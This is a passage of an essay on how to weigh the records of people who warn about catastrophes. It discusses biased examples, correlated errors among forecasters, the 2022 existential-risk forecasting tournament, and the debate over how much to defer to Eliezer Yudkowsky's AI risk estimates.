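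They contrast this with asteroids. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. Because asteroids of all sizes obey the same physics, astronomers can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases. No such relationship links small computer accidents to human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument against people who give high probabilities, but it applies to sceptics too. If AI is too unlike anything in the past for useful comparison, the failure of warnings about overpopulation can't make a warning about AI less credible. A critic who accepts their argument has to give up the claim that such warnings usually fail, and argue about the danger itself.

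They also say that comparison classes can be more or less suitable. A poor comparison may deserve a little weight, and a listener who rejects every class still needs a starting estimate. He might reasonably put his credence in a danger without precedent anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, and accept that a good argument could change it a lot. For the agronomist's fungus he can be more precise, because plant diseases have destroyed harvests before.

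The problem affects a source's own record too. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't believe the forecaster, because skill with elections is no evidence of skill with aliens. Likewise, a bad record in one field is no evidence of a lack of skill in an unrelated one.

### Coffee, tobacco and other remembered cases

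Most people who say that warnings usually fail are remembering an example rather than counting cases. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses a writer who recounted old fears about coffee and concluded, in effect, that AI would be safe because coffee was. Alexander considers this no better than arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

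Alexander looks for a more sensible argument behind the example. It might illustrate a rule that technologies seldom go wrong, but people cite overpopulation and global cooling in the same way, and those aren't technologies. It might remind the listener of many other panics that came to nothing, such as the one about violent video games. But the listener can just as easily remember dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To draw a conclusion from the panics, somebody would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers. He thinks that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

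How much one example shows depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose we want to know whether 90% of warnings are false or only 50%. If the speaker picks a warning at random and it turns out to be false, that favours the higher figure by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. But if they searched until they found a false one, they would have succeeded in either case, so the example has a likelihood ratio of 1. The coffee example was almost certainly found by searching.

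Even the coffee case is open to dispute. People once feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. A different fear, that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, is one of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases, and they class it as an alarm on which no regulator acted.

People who defend warnings also choose their examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to mention Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander once thought this a useful lesson in humility, but he came to see that it has the same form as the argument about coffee. Experts have also dismissed perpetual motion machines as impossible, and they were right, so Rutherford's mistake shows only that such dismissals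 can be wrong, which hardly anybody denies.

A long list of failed dismissals has the same weakness. If experts dismissed 10,000 suspected dangers and were wrong about 100, a critic could fill a book with their mistakes even though they were right 99% of the time. Correct dismissals get little attention because no disaster follows them. The European Environment Agency's collection of ignored warnings is useful for studying why authorities fail to act, but not for estimating how often they do.

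Alexander also says that many prophecies of mass death have come true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS, but he doesn't say who predicted them. Baldwin and others did warn of another world war. However, a plague that nobody warned of counts as a miss and doesn't improve the record of warnings. It does show that people aren't safe just because nobody has raised an alarm.

Some defenders of warnings collect old fears that came true in an unexpected way. For example, people who worried that writing would weaken the memory were partly right, since few of us can now recite long poems. But a sceptic who thinks that humans fear new things too much can accept every item on such a list, because his claim is about how often people overestimate dangers. Only an unbiased sample can test that claim. The list also combines fears of cultural decline with fears of mass death, and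 the accuracy of one kind is a poor guide to the accuracy of the other.

Memory probably distorts the record in both directions. People easily recall and mock a failed prediction with a famous date, such as 1 January 2000. A warning that led people to remove the danger is easier to forget, and a warning that everyone came to accept no longer seems like an alarm. But people also remember the few who foresaw a great disaster better than the many who predicted disasters that never came.

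### What a fair set of warnings would need

To find out how often warnings of catastrophe are right, a researcher would have to choose them without knowing how they turned out. She could take, for instance, every such warning in certain newspapers and scientific journals in every fifth year from 1900, which would include warnings that nobody now remembers. She should leave out books about false alarms or ignored prophets, because their writers chose the cases for their outcomes.

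Anyone compiling a source's record would need to note what each warning said at the time: the event, its size, the period, any stated probability, and whether it assumed that nobody would act. They should also note whether the warning rested on scripture, a model or experiments, and how many specialists supported it. Listeners could then compare a new warning with the past ones most like it. Repeated warnings about one danger, such as a thousand articles about overpopulation, should count as one case for some purposes because they are not independent tests.

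She would also need to include the suspected dangers that experts dismissed. Without them, she could calculate the false alarm ratio but not the false alarm rate, and she couldn't compare the records of those who warn and those who dismiss.

The people who score the outcomes should follow rules she wrote beforehand and, where possible, not know who gave each warning. They would have to separate dangers that never existed from dangers that somebody averted, and many cases would remain doubtful. She should report the result with the doubtful cases counted each way, since Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases show how much that choice can change the result.

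Such a dataset would be of limited use because global catastrophes are rare. If it contained 300 unrelated warnings and none had come true, the true share of correct warnings could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of finding none. A 1% chance of a billion deaths may justify a large effort to prevent them. No dataset can contain a correct warning of human extinction, so researchers would have to judge such warnings partly by how well similar reasoning had predicted smaller disasters.

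## Errors shared between warnings and between forecasters

If a source exaggerated the danger from computers, how much we should doubt its warning about a virus depends on whether the same error affected both. The earlier calculation for ten failed warnings assumed that a source exaggerates every danger by the same factor, but real mistakes are seldom so regular. Some errors affect every warning, just as bathroom scales that read 10% too heavy get everyone's weight wrong. Others affect only one warning, like misreading the dial once.

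A mistake about one danger is evidence of a mistake about another only if the same cause could have produced both. Suppose a source overestimated the danger of the Y2K bug because it assumed that organisations never repair a fault until it has done damage. The same assumption would make it overestimate the danger of a slow-spreading crop disease, and perhaps a pandemic, but not an exploding star, which nobody could prevent. If the source had instead misread a table of test results for computer chips, a listener could infer almost nothing about its other warnings.

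Paul Ehrlich had predicted mass starvation before he warned of nuclear winter in the 1980s. The famine forecast failed largely because farmers raised their yields much faster than he expected. The nuclear winter warning depended on how much smoke burning cities would produce and how long it would block the sun, so his mistake about crop yields was only weak evidence against it. The mistake was stronger evidence against any claim he made about how badly people would cope afterwards.

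### A common part and a part peculiar to the topic

We can put numbers on this by measuring each overstatement as the source's probability divided by the best later estimate. It helps to use a logarithmic scale, on which a tenfold overstatement counts as 1, a hundredfold one as 2, an accurate estimate as 0 and a tenfold understatement as −1. Each overstatement then has two parts:

overstatement = common part + part peculiar to the topic

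The common part is the same for all the source's warnings, like the fault in the scales. The other part varies from topic to topic and averages zero. The correlation between topics, r, is the share of the variation in overstatements that comes from the common part. If r is 0, overstatements on different topics are unrelated, and if r is 1, the source overstates every topic by the same amount.

Suppose analysts have assessed n of the source's warnings and found an average overstatement of m. That average contains the whole common part, but the peculiar parts have partly cancelled out, so their variance has shrunk from 1 − r to (1 − r)/n, taking the total variance of one overstatement as 1. The share of the average that the listener should carry over to the next warning is therefore r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/n), which gives

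expected overstatement of the next warning = m × nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If four earlier warnings were overstated tenfold on average, m is 1 on the log scale. With r at 0.5, the expected overstatement of a new warning is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8, which is about sixfold, so the listener should cut a warning of 10% to about 1.6%. With r at only 0.1, the expected overstatement is 0.31, or about twofold, and the listener should cut the same warning to about 5%.

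If the assessed estimates were ten times too high on average, the table shows how many times too high the listener should expect the next one to be.

| Correlation between topics | One warning assessed | Four assessed | Ten assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 9.4 | 9.8 |

When the errors in a source's warnings are only weakly correlated, one exaggerated warning gives us little reason to doubt the next. A long record of exaggeration is still a reason for doubt, because ten unrelated errors would be unlikely to all be exaggerations.

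The formula assumes that the listener initially expected no exaggeration on average. If he already believed that people who warn of catastrophe overstate threefold, he should apply the formula only to the difference between threefold and tenfold. With four assessed warnings and r at 0.1, he should then divide the next estimate by about four instead of two.

The result is also a middle value, and a credence must reflect the whole range. Suppose the listener thinks the source has overstated its new 10% warning either twofold or twentyfold, with equal chances. The middle value on the logarithmic scale is again about sixfold, which would reduce the 10% to 1.6%. But the two possible corrected probabilities are 5% and 0.5%, and their average is about 2.8%. Uncertainty about how much a source exaggerates is therefore a reason to discount its warnings somewhat less than the middle value suggests.

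### Finding out whether a source overstated

The listener can't estimate m from outcomes alone, since a catastrophe that never came may have been as likely as the source said. Somebody has to work out what probability the evidence supported, by testing equipment, doing the physics or counting similar cases. For example, we know that forecasts of failing embedded chips in 2000 were at least 2,000 times too high because of later tests, not because the New Year was quiet. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s, so warnings about it shouldn't go into the average.

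Errors about tiny probabilities can badly distort the average. Suppose a source in 1999 gave a collider disaster one chance in a million, and physicists later put it at one in a trillion. That is an overstatement of 6 on the logarithmic scale. Averaging it with three accurate warnings gives m = 1.5. At r = 0.5, the listener would then have to cut the source's next estimate about sixteenfold. It would be silly to cut a 10% warning about a pandemic that much because the source once confused two very small numbers. It is fairer to compare the source's collider estimate with what a careful physicist would have said in 1999, when the safety arguments still had gaps.

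Analysts also tend to examine the warnings that look most exaggerated. If a source overstated four of its ten warnings tenfold and got the other six right, a critic who assesses only the four overstated ones will find m = 1 and recommend a sixfold cut at r = 0.5. With all ten included, m is 0.4 and the cut is 2.3-fold.

The spread of a source's mistakes gives some idea of r. One source may have overstated each of four dangers between seven and fourteen times. A second source may have overstated one danger a thousandfold and another a hundredfold, been right about a third, and understated a fourth tenfold. Both overstated danger tenfold on average (using the geometric mean), but only the first source's mistakes look like a consistent bias shared by all its warnings.

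### How much agreement is worth

A listener who distrusts a single source may be more impressed when ten people give the same warning, but how much their agreement adds depends on how correlated their errors about that danger are. If they all rely on the same faulty report, their agreement adds nothing to it. Similarly, a queen who hears several cult members agree that a volcano is quiet has no more evidence than if she had heard from one of them.

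Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of forecasters with correlated errors is worth only as much as a smaller group with independent ones. If n forecasters are equally good and every pair of them has the same correlation r, then

equivalent number of independent forecasters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters whose errors correlate at r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them can exceed 1/r, which here is 2, because averaging removes the errors each forecaster makes separately but not the error they share. Clemen and Winkler call these upper limits "remarkably low", and a later note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), tries to explain the surprising result intuitively.

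Suppose each forecaster's warning has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the listener starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000. Ten independent warnings would multiply the odds by 5^10, or nearly ten million, and leave him almost certain. If the ten are equivalent to only 1.8 independent warnings, the odds rise about nineteenfold and his credence reaches about 2%. If the correlation r is 0.1, the ten are equivalent to 5.3 independent warnings and his credence should be about 83%. His conclusion therefore depends far more on the number used for the correlation, which he can seldom measure well, than on the number of forecasters. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, an earlier paper on merging expert opinions, also found the combined result quite sensitive to dependence.

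### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on how people's errors about catastrophes are correlated comes from a tournament held between June and October 2022. Its organisers, Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock of the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 169 people. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments on questions such as who would win a foreign election. The other 80 were experts, most of whom specialised in artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, biological dangers or climate change.

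Karger describes the procedure in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first gave their estimates alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw what other teams had said. The organisers paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful, and set money aside to reward accurate answers to short-run questions in later years. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the participants, so the organisers also asked them to predict what the other participants would say.

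Everyone estimated the chance of human extinction, and of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The table gives the median estimates up to 2100. For AI and nuclear weapons, the expert estimates come from specialists in each subject.

| Danger by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
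| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The estimates changed little over four months of argument. For AI, the experts came down from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38%, and Karger suspects that news about AI safety may have caused part of the change.

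The estimates for different dangers were also highly correlated, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants who gave higher figures for AI also gave higher figures, on average, for biological dangers and nuclear weapons. The available evidence supports only one probability for each danger, or at most a narrow range, so if one participant's figures for AI, viruses and nuclear war are all ten times another's, at least one of them must be badly wrong about all three. The correlation between estimates is therefore also a correlation between errors, which suggests that r in the first formula is fairly high for these three dangers. If later analysis showed that a participant had greatly exaggerated the risk of nuclear war, a listener should expect that participant's figures for AI and viruses to be too high as well.

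An error that everybody makes equally would not show up in this correlation, which only reflects how people differ. The organisers found one possible example when they asked several hundred members of the public the same questions. The median answers were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. They then showed the same people eight or ten events with known small probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for AI.

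The second answers aren't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the smallest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest figure left. But the change of wording moved the answer by a factor of 750,000, which casts doubt on every figure in the table above, since all the participants answered without such examples. One Institute staff member expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected than the public, because experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is probably right, but even a hundredth of the public's shift would have been very large.

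### Why people make the same mistakes

Forecasters may share a premise, such as that governments react too late to every danger, or they may have read the same things. During the tournament, one expert explained that the forecast rested on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster answered that this was only one philosopher's opinion. If ten experts do the same, a listener hears Ord's estimate ten times but should count it only once. Ord's figures may be good, so experts who share them don't necessarily share a mistake. *Combining Overlapping Information* reports that when expert opinions depend on each other because of shared information, this dependence can affect the result of merging them in surprising ways.

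The estimates people give before they talk to each other are the most useful for this purpose. The tournament collected such estimates at the start, and they changed little afterwards. This suggests that participants copied each other little during the tournament and that most of what they had in common was there before it began.

Some of it probably came from how people enter a field. Someone who thinks AI can't cause a catastrophe is unlikely to spend a career preventing one, so a survey of people who work on the problem will mostly reach those who already believed in the danger. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about such risks is common. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend months on the project. Of those experts, 51% dropped out, compared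 with 19% of the superforecasters.

Selection also affected the superforecasters. Three told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The experts who took part may have been less worried than some of their colleagues, because the most alarmed had more urgent work to do.

Temperament is the hardest cause to establish. A commenter on the Institute's announcement proposed giving participants a personality test, and guessed that those who worried about AI would score higher on neuroticism and openness to unusual ideas. An anxious person may well find every danger more likely, which would produce the pattern in the tournament. But several other causes would produce the same pattern, so without the test this explanation remains a guess.

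### A general bias or a general view of the world

A critic of people who warn about many things may treat the correlation as proof of bias. Viruses, bombs and computers have little in common, so if the same people give high figures for all three, the figures seem to depend more on who is forecasting than on the dangers themselves.

But people have to deal with all of these dangers, so anyone who thinks that governments are bad at cooperating, or that institutions fail under pressure, has a reason to raise all three estimates. One danger can also increase another. If AI makes it easier to design a virus, somebody who expects rapid progress in AI should worry more about viruses too. On this view, a pessimist about many dangers is like a doctor who expects a frail patient to suffer badly from flu, a fall or an operation. If the doctor has overestimated the patient's frailty, that one mistake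 will make all three predictions too pessimistic.

The figures for natural extinction count against the cruder version of the charge, that experts inflate every small probability, because the experts' median was the same as the superforecasters'. Karger had expected that experts might be more worried about everything, and he took this result as evidence against that. However, there are good data on asteroids, so temperament could make little difference to the estimate of a participant who looked them up. A bias that operates only where data are scarce would also produce agreement about asteroids and disagreement about AI.

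The published version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gives more support to bias as an explanation. It reports that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. This is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their view, and doing so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk.

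None of this is decisive, because someone who correctly expects a danger to grow over decades should also give moderate forecasts for next year and high ones for 2100. A person who holds an unusual view may also misjudge how common it is, whether or not the view is right. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some people may be far too pessimistic and others far too optimistic, but he thought it impossible to distinguish this from the risks really being correlated.

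A second project looked more closely at the reasons for such differences by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, half of them concerned and half sceptical. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant about 30. The participants searched for questions with answers due by 2030 that might narrow their disagreement, but they expected even the best one to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

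Karger thinks that the sceptics and the concerned group understood each other's arguments well but started from different pictures of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had quickly wiped out several other species. Yet when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, the sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing one, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics' answer shows that they did not think humanity could withstand anything. At least in this small group, the two sides' general views seem to have differed more on how fast things happen than on how fragile the world is.

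On both readings, a person who is wrong about one of these dangers is probably wrong about the others in the same direction, but the readings differ on who is wrong. The correlation therefore justifies believing a source's warnings much less once somebody has shown that the source exaggerated, but it doesn't itself show that the source did.

### What happened to the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, neither beat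 a simple rule that assumed no change or one that continued the existing trend.

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
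| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four questions depended largely on how fast AI was improving in general, so anyone who got that wrong was likely to get all four wrong. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, however, the four questions count as only 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to roughly 5 to 1. This still favours the experts, but much less than four wins out of four suggests.

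By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. On all six of these questions, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The experts on the two subjects were mostly different people, so we can't attribute the pattern to individual personalities, but specialists may share a tendency to expect their own field to advance quickly.

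The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but it had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of the dangers. The results therefore don't justify either dismissing the pessimists as poor forecasters or believing them because they forecast well.

This does not show that skill makes no difference. The participants' accuracy varied little, and there were only 38 questions, many about unlikely events that did not occur. People who disagreed sharply about 2100 had also made surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years, so the early results could hardly show who was more accurate. More questions come due in 2030, but the skill needed to forecast the price of hydrogen may have little to do with the skill needed to judge whether a technology could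 end civilisation.

The follow-up also gives a rough idea of how much agreement is worth. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so many of their mistakes must have been independent and cancelled out. But nearly everyone underestimated progress in AI, so those errors did not cancel out. Nobody could have told which kind of mistake the forecasters were making just from how closely they agreed.

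### Errors that sceptics share

These points about alarm apply equally to reassurance. If later analysis showed that a sceptic had understated four dangers tenfold on average, a listener should raise the sceptic's next estimate about sixfold at r = 0.5. Agreement among ten sceptics who all assume that the world changes slowly is no stronger evidence than agreement among ten pessimists who all assume that it is fragile.

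Superforecasters have a particular reason to err together. They earned the title on questions that mostly ran for a year or two, and over such periods the safest forecast is often that little will change. A habit of forecasting little change will make most of them wrong at once when something changes fast. Their forecasts of AI progress seem to be an example, since they gave the lower probability on all four questions.

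Some participants gave a probability of exactly zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counted 5 of 157 who did so for human extinction by 2100, 7 of 163 for extinction caused by AI, and 10 of 161 for extinction caused by nuclear war. A few may have been rounding down. Taken literally, though, zero is the most extreme estimate possible, because by Bayes' theorem no evidence could raise it. If there is any risk at all, zero understates it infinitely on the logarithmic scale.

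Experts and superforecasters each have their own shared errors, so a listener gains more by consulting a few people from each camp than many from one. Suppose the correlation between errors is 0.5 within each camp and zero between them. Five experts are then worth about 1.7 independent forecasters, and so are five superforecasters. Together the ten are worth 3.3, compared with 1.8 for ten people from the same camp. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the two groups read some of the same books and, in this tournament, answered questions in the same form.

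## The dispute over the record of people who warn about AI

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done as much as anyone to start research on the dangers of AI, wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. This frightened many people new to the subject, partly because he believed it. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, answered that they should be wary of treating his confidence as evidence. The argument that followed is a good test case because the main participants agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disagreed about what a listener should do.

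Garfinkel was writing about deference, which means moving one's credence towards a source's because the source holds it. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) at a few per cent. But he thought Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

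### The predictions Garfinkel chose

In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. He considered its deliberate misuse virtually certain, so he expected human extinction unless somebody built a superintelligent AI first. He helped found an institute largely to build one. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

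In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers who have little computing power but find some deep insight. They write an AI that can improve itself, and it soon takes over the world. Garfinkel thinks the arguments for this scenario were weak, and points out that AI has since advanced through huge amounts of computing power and data. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of disaster from AI at around 50%, which Garfinkel considers far higher than Yudkowsky's arguments then supported.

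Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He defended the choice by saying that Yudkowsky already had many admirers and often drew attention to his own successes. Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky was only about twenty in 1999. He still counted the nanotechnology prediction because it closely resembles the current one about AI and Yudkowsky had already thought hard about the subject.

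Of these predictions, only the one about nanotechnology is a warning of catastrophe whose date has passed. The technology never arrived, so Yudkowsky was wrong about the date, but nobody knows whether it would have killed everyone. If his guess meant a 60% chance of nanotechnology by 2010, the failed prediction favours a sceptic over him by 2.5 to 1, assuming the sceptic gave it no chance. The 2001 prediction was a hope rather than a warning, but he stated it more firmly. If he meant 90%, its failure favours the sceptic by 10 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios would overstate the evidence against him, because both predictions may have come from the same belief that technology was about to change very suddenly.

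Garfinkel picked failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often Yudkowsky is wrong. But they show that he has been very confident on thin evidence about a question much like the current one. A newcomer who had heard only about his successes needed to know that.

### Mistakes in a new field

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote the most popular reply beneath Garfinkel's essay. He argued that opening up a new subject is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Most people with cleaner records, he said, have never made a big claim about AI, often because they lacked the early insights that would have led them to one. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deference is mainly useful for choosing which ideas to take seriously, and for that he would defer to Yudkowsky before almost anyone else.

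Ngo is right that a person who has made no predictions has not shown good judgement. Such a person can avoid false alarms without knowing anything, like a forecaster who never warns of a tornado. Ngo also pointed out that some people state the probability their own reasoning leads them to, while others first adjust it towards the opinions of people they respect. Those who don't adjust will sound more extreme. But a listener who wants to combine several opinions has reason to prefer unadjusted ones, because with adjusted ones he may count the same opinion several times.

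Garfinkel replied that someone can be an original thinker without their probabilities deserving extra weight. The first person to take a laboratory origin for Covid-19 seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it happened. He added that someone can be early because they are too confident. A source that warns indiscriminately would often be early too. Yudkowsky's early warnings about AI are therefore good evidence that his arguments are worth reading, but much weaker evidence that 99% is a better estimate than 10%.

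Ngo's best evidence was that the effective altruism movement had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's view of AI over ten years. Some members had no doubt checked the arguments and found them good. Others had probably deferred to him, and if so, their agreement is no reason for anyone else to defer to him. Garfinkel suspected that deference was common, because Yudkowsky's announcement that everyone would die caused a great stir although it contained few new arguments. Another participant answered that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the preceding months, so readers may have been responding to those.

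### Less weight or a corrected number

Ngo described two ways to handle an overconfident source. One is to give less weight to the source than to cautious, better-calibrated people, which is how he understood Garfinkel's advice. Ngo preferred the other, which is to correct the source's numbers for overconfidence and then give the corrected view a good deal of weight.

Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and every other researcher gives them 10%. These are Ngo's figures, and he proposed halving the 90% to 45% and giving the result 30% of the weight:

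0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

If the listener instead leaves the 90% alone but treats Yudkowsky as one of ten equal researchers, he gets

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%

The choice of remedy hardly matters for this one credence, but it matters more when the source has opinions on many questions. If the source, like Sergeant Finley, has poor calibration but good discrimination, the listener should correct its numbers and keep using them. If its discrimination is poor, the listener should give its opinions little weight.

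We can't tell from Garfinkel's examples which kind of source Yudkowsky is, because Yudkowsky expected something dramatic in all of them. To judge how well he can tell which dramatic possibilities will happen, someone would also have to collect the ones he examined and dismissed, and see how those turned out.

### When a twofold error matters

Ngo argued that the size of the correction rarely affects decisions. If Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, he would score badly as a forecaster. But someone deciding whether to fund an AI safety research project faces so many larger uncertainties that halving his probabilities would rarely change the decision.

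Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, and gave the example of work to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. In the long run, such work helps only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Shah had heard that Yudkowsky put the chance of disaster from AI at about 99.99%. At that figure, the work matters in one case in 10,000, compared with one in two if the chance is 50%.

The two men could both be right about the arithmetic because one was looking at the chance of disaster and the other at the chance of escaping it. Lowering the chance of disaster from 99.99% to 50% only halves it, but makes the chance of escape 5,000 times larger. Someone choosing between projects within AI safety can often ignore a twofold error in the chance of disaster, but the same error could change the decision of someone considering whether to move money from pandemics to AI.

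Shah noted that the 99.99% figure was second-hand. Another estimate in the discussion was 95%, on the view that Yudkowsky quoted higher figures only when he left out "miracles", meaning cases in which his own claims were too pessimistic. At 95%, the work on pandemics would be ten times less valuable than at 50%, which is still a large difference but far smaller than the factor of 5,000 at 99.99%.

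Ngo then proposed that, instead of averaging probabilities, a listener should give each coherent view of the world a share of his money and time, and follow each view on the questions most central to it. Shah accepted this as reasonable, but observed that the shares then matter as much as the probabilities did before, since cutting a view's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of everything the listener has. Ngo wanted to set the shares by how well each person's past advice would have worked out. Shah thought this the most relevant measure, but rated it one out of ten for ease of use. Past predictions remain the more practical test for a listener who only wants to know what to believe.

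### Garfinkel's second thoughts

After several days of argument, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either defended his claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or dropped it, because he had never weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience. He said that some years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. When he came to write, he said, he picked the first examples that came to mind, then realised he could not defend that general claim and called the examples cherry-picked instead.

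He still believed that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. One critic objected that Yudkowsky's two clearest failures, about nanotechnology and about his team's AI, both come from the same early stage of his career. I think anyone counting fairly has to accept this objection, because two mistakes made within about two years are little evidence about a person's judgement two decades later.

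Another objection was that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction was no worse than a silly school essay. Garfinkel had a good reply, that few twenty-year-olds conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years trying to prevent it. Yudkowsky's work shows that he meant the warning seriously, so he can't now say that he was describing only a remote possibility. A supporter replied that acting on an unusual belief is better than holding it idly. Acting on it may be to Yudkowsky's credit, but it doesn't make the belief more accurate.

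### Looking for failed warnings about AI

Critics often charge that people who worry about AI have cried wolf for years. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for a British campaign, lists warnings about lost jobs, imminent risks and loss of control, and concludes that "None of that has come to pass". It also cites Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Elon Musk's that a man would walk on Mars within ten.

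The promises about spam and Mars weren't warnings, and most people who warn about AI didn't make them. A listener may fairly conclude from those promises that technology bosses are bad at predicting dates. Jones also attacks Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, for estimating a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years. Hubinger made that estimate in September 2026, so it could not have been proved wrong by October.

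Around the beginning of 2025, a supporter of AI safety work looked for failed warnings, meaning specific predictions of an AI catastrophe whose date had passed. Several published claims that such warnings had failed cited none. The writer then asked for examples on Twitter. The request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic to the writer's side, and nobody supplied a prediction that qualified. The closest was a report, which the writer could not confirm, that the protest group Stop AI had once claimed that any model trained with more than 10^23 calculations might suddenly cause human extinction.

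The appeal found no failed predictions, which is some evidence that they are rare, though a search by an opponent would be more convincing. Suppose the appeal had a 30% chance of finding nothing if failed predictions were common, and a 90% chance if they were rare. Finding nothing then favours "rare" by 3 to 1. The appeal also covered only AI. A search that included nanotechnology would have found at least one failure by a leading figure, Yudkowsky's 1999 warning, which was about extinction and gave a date.

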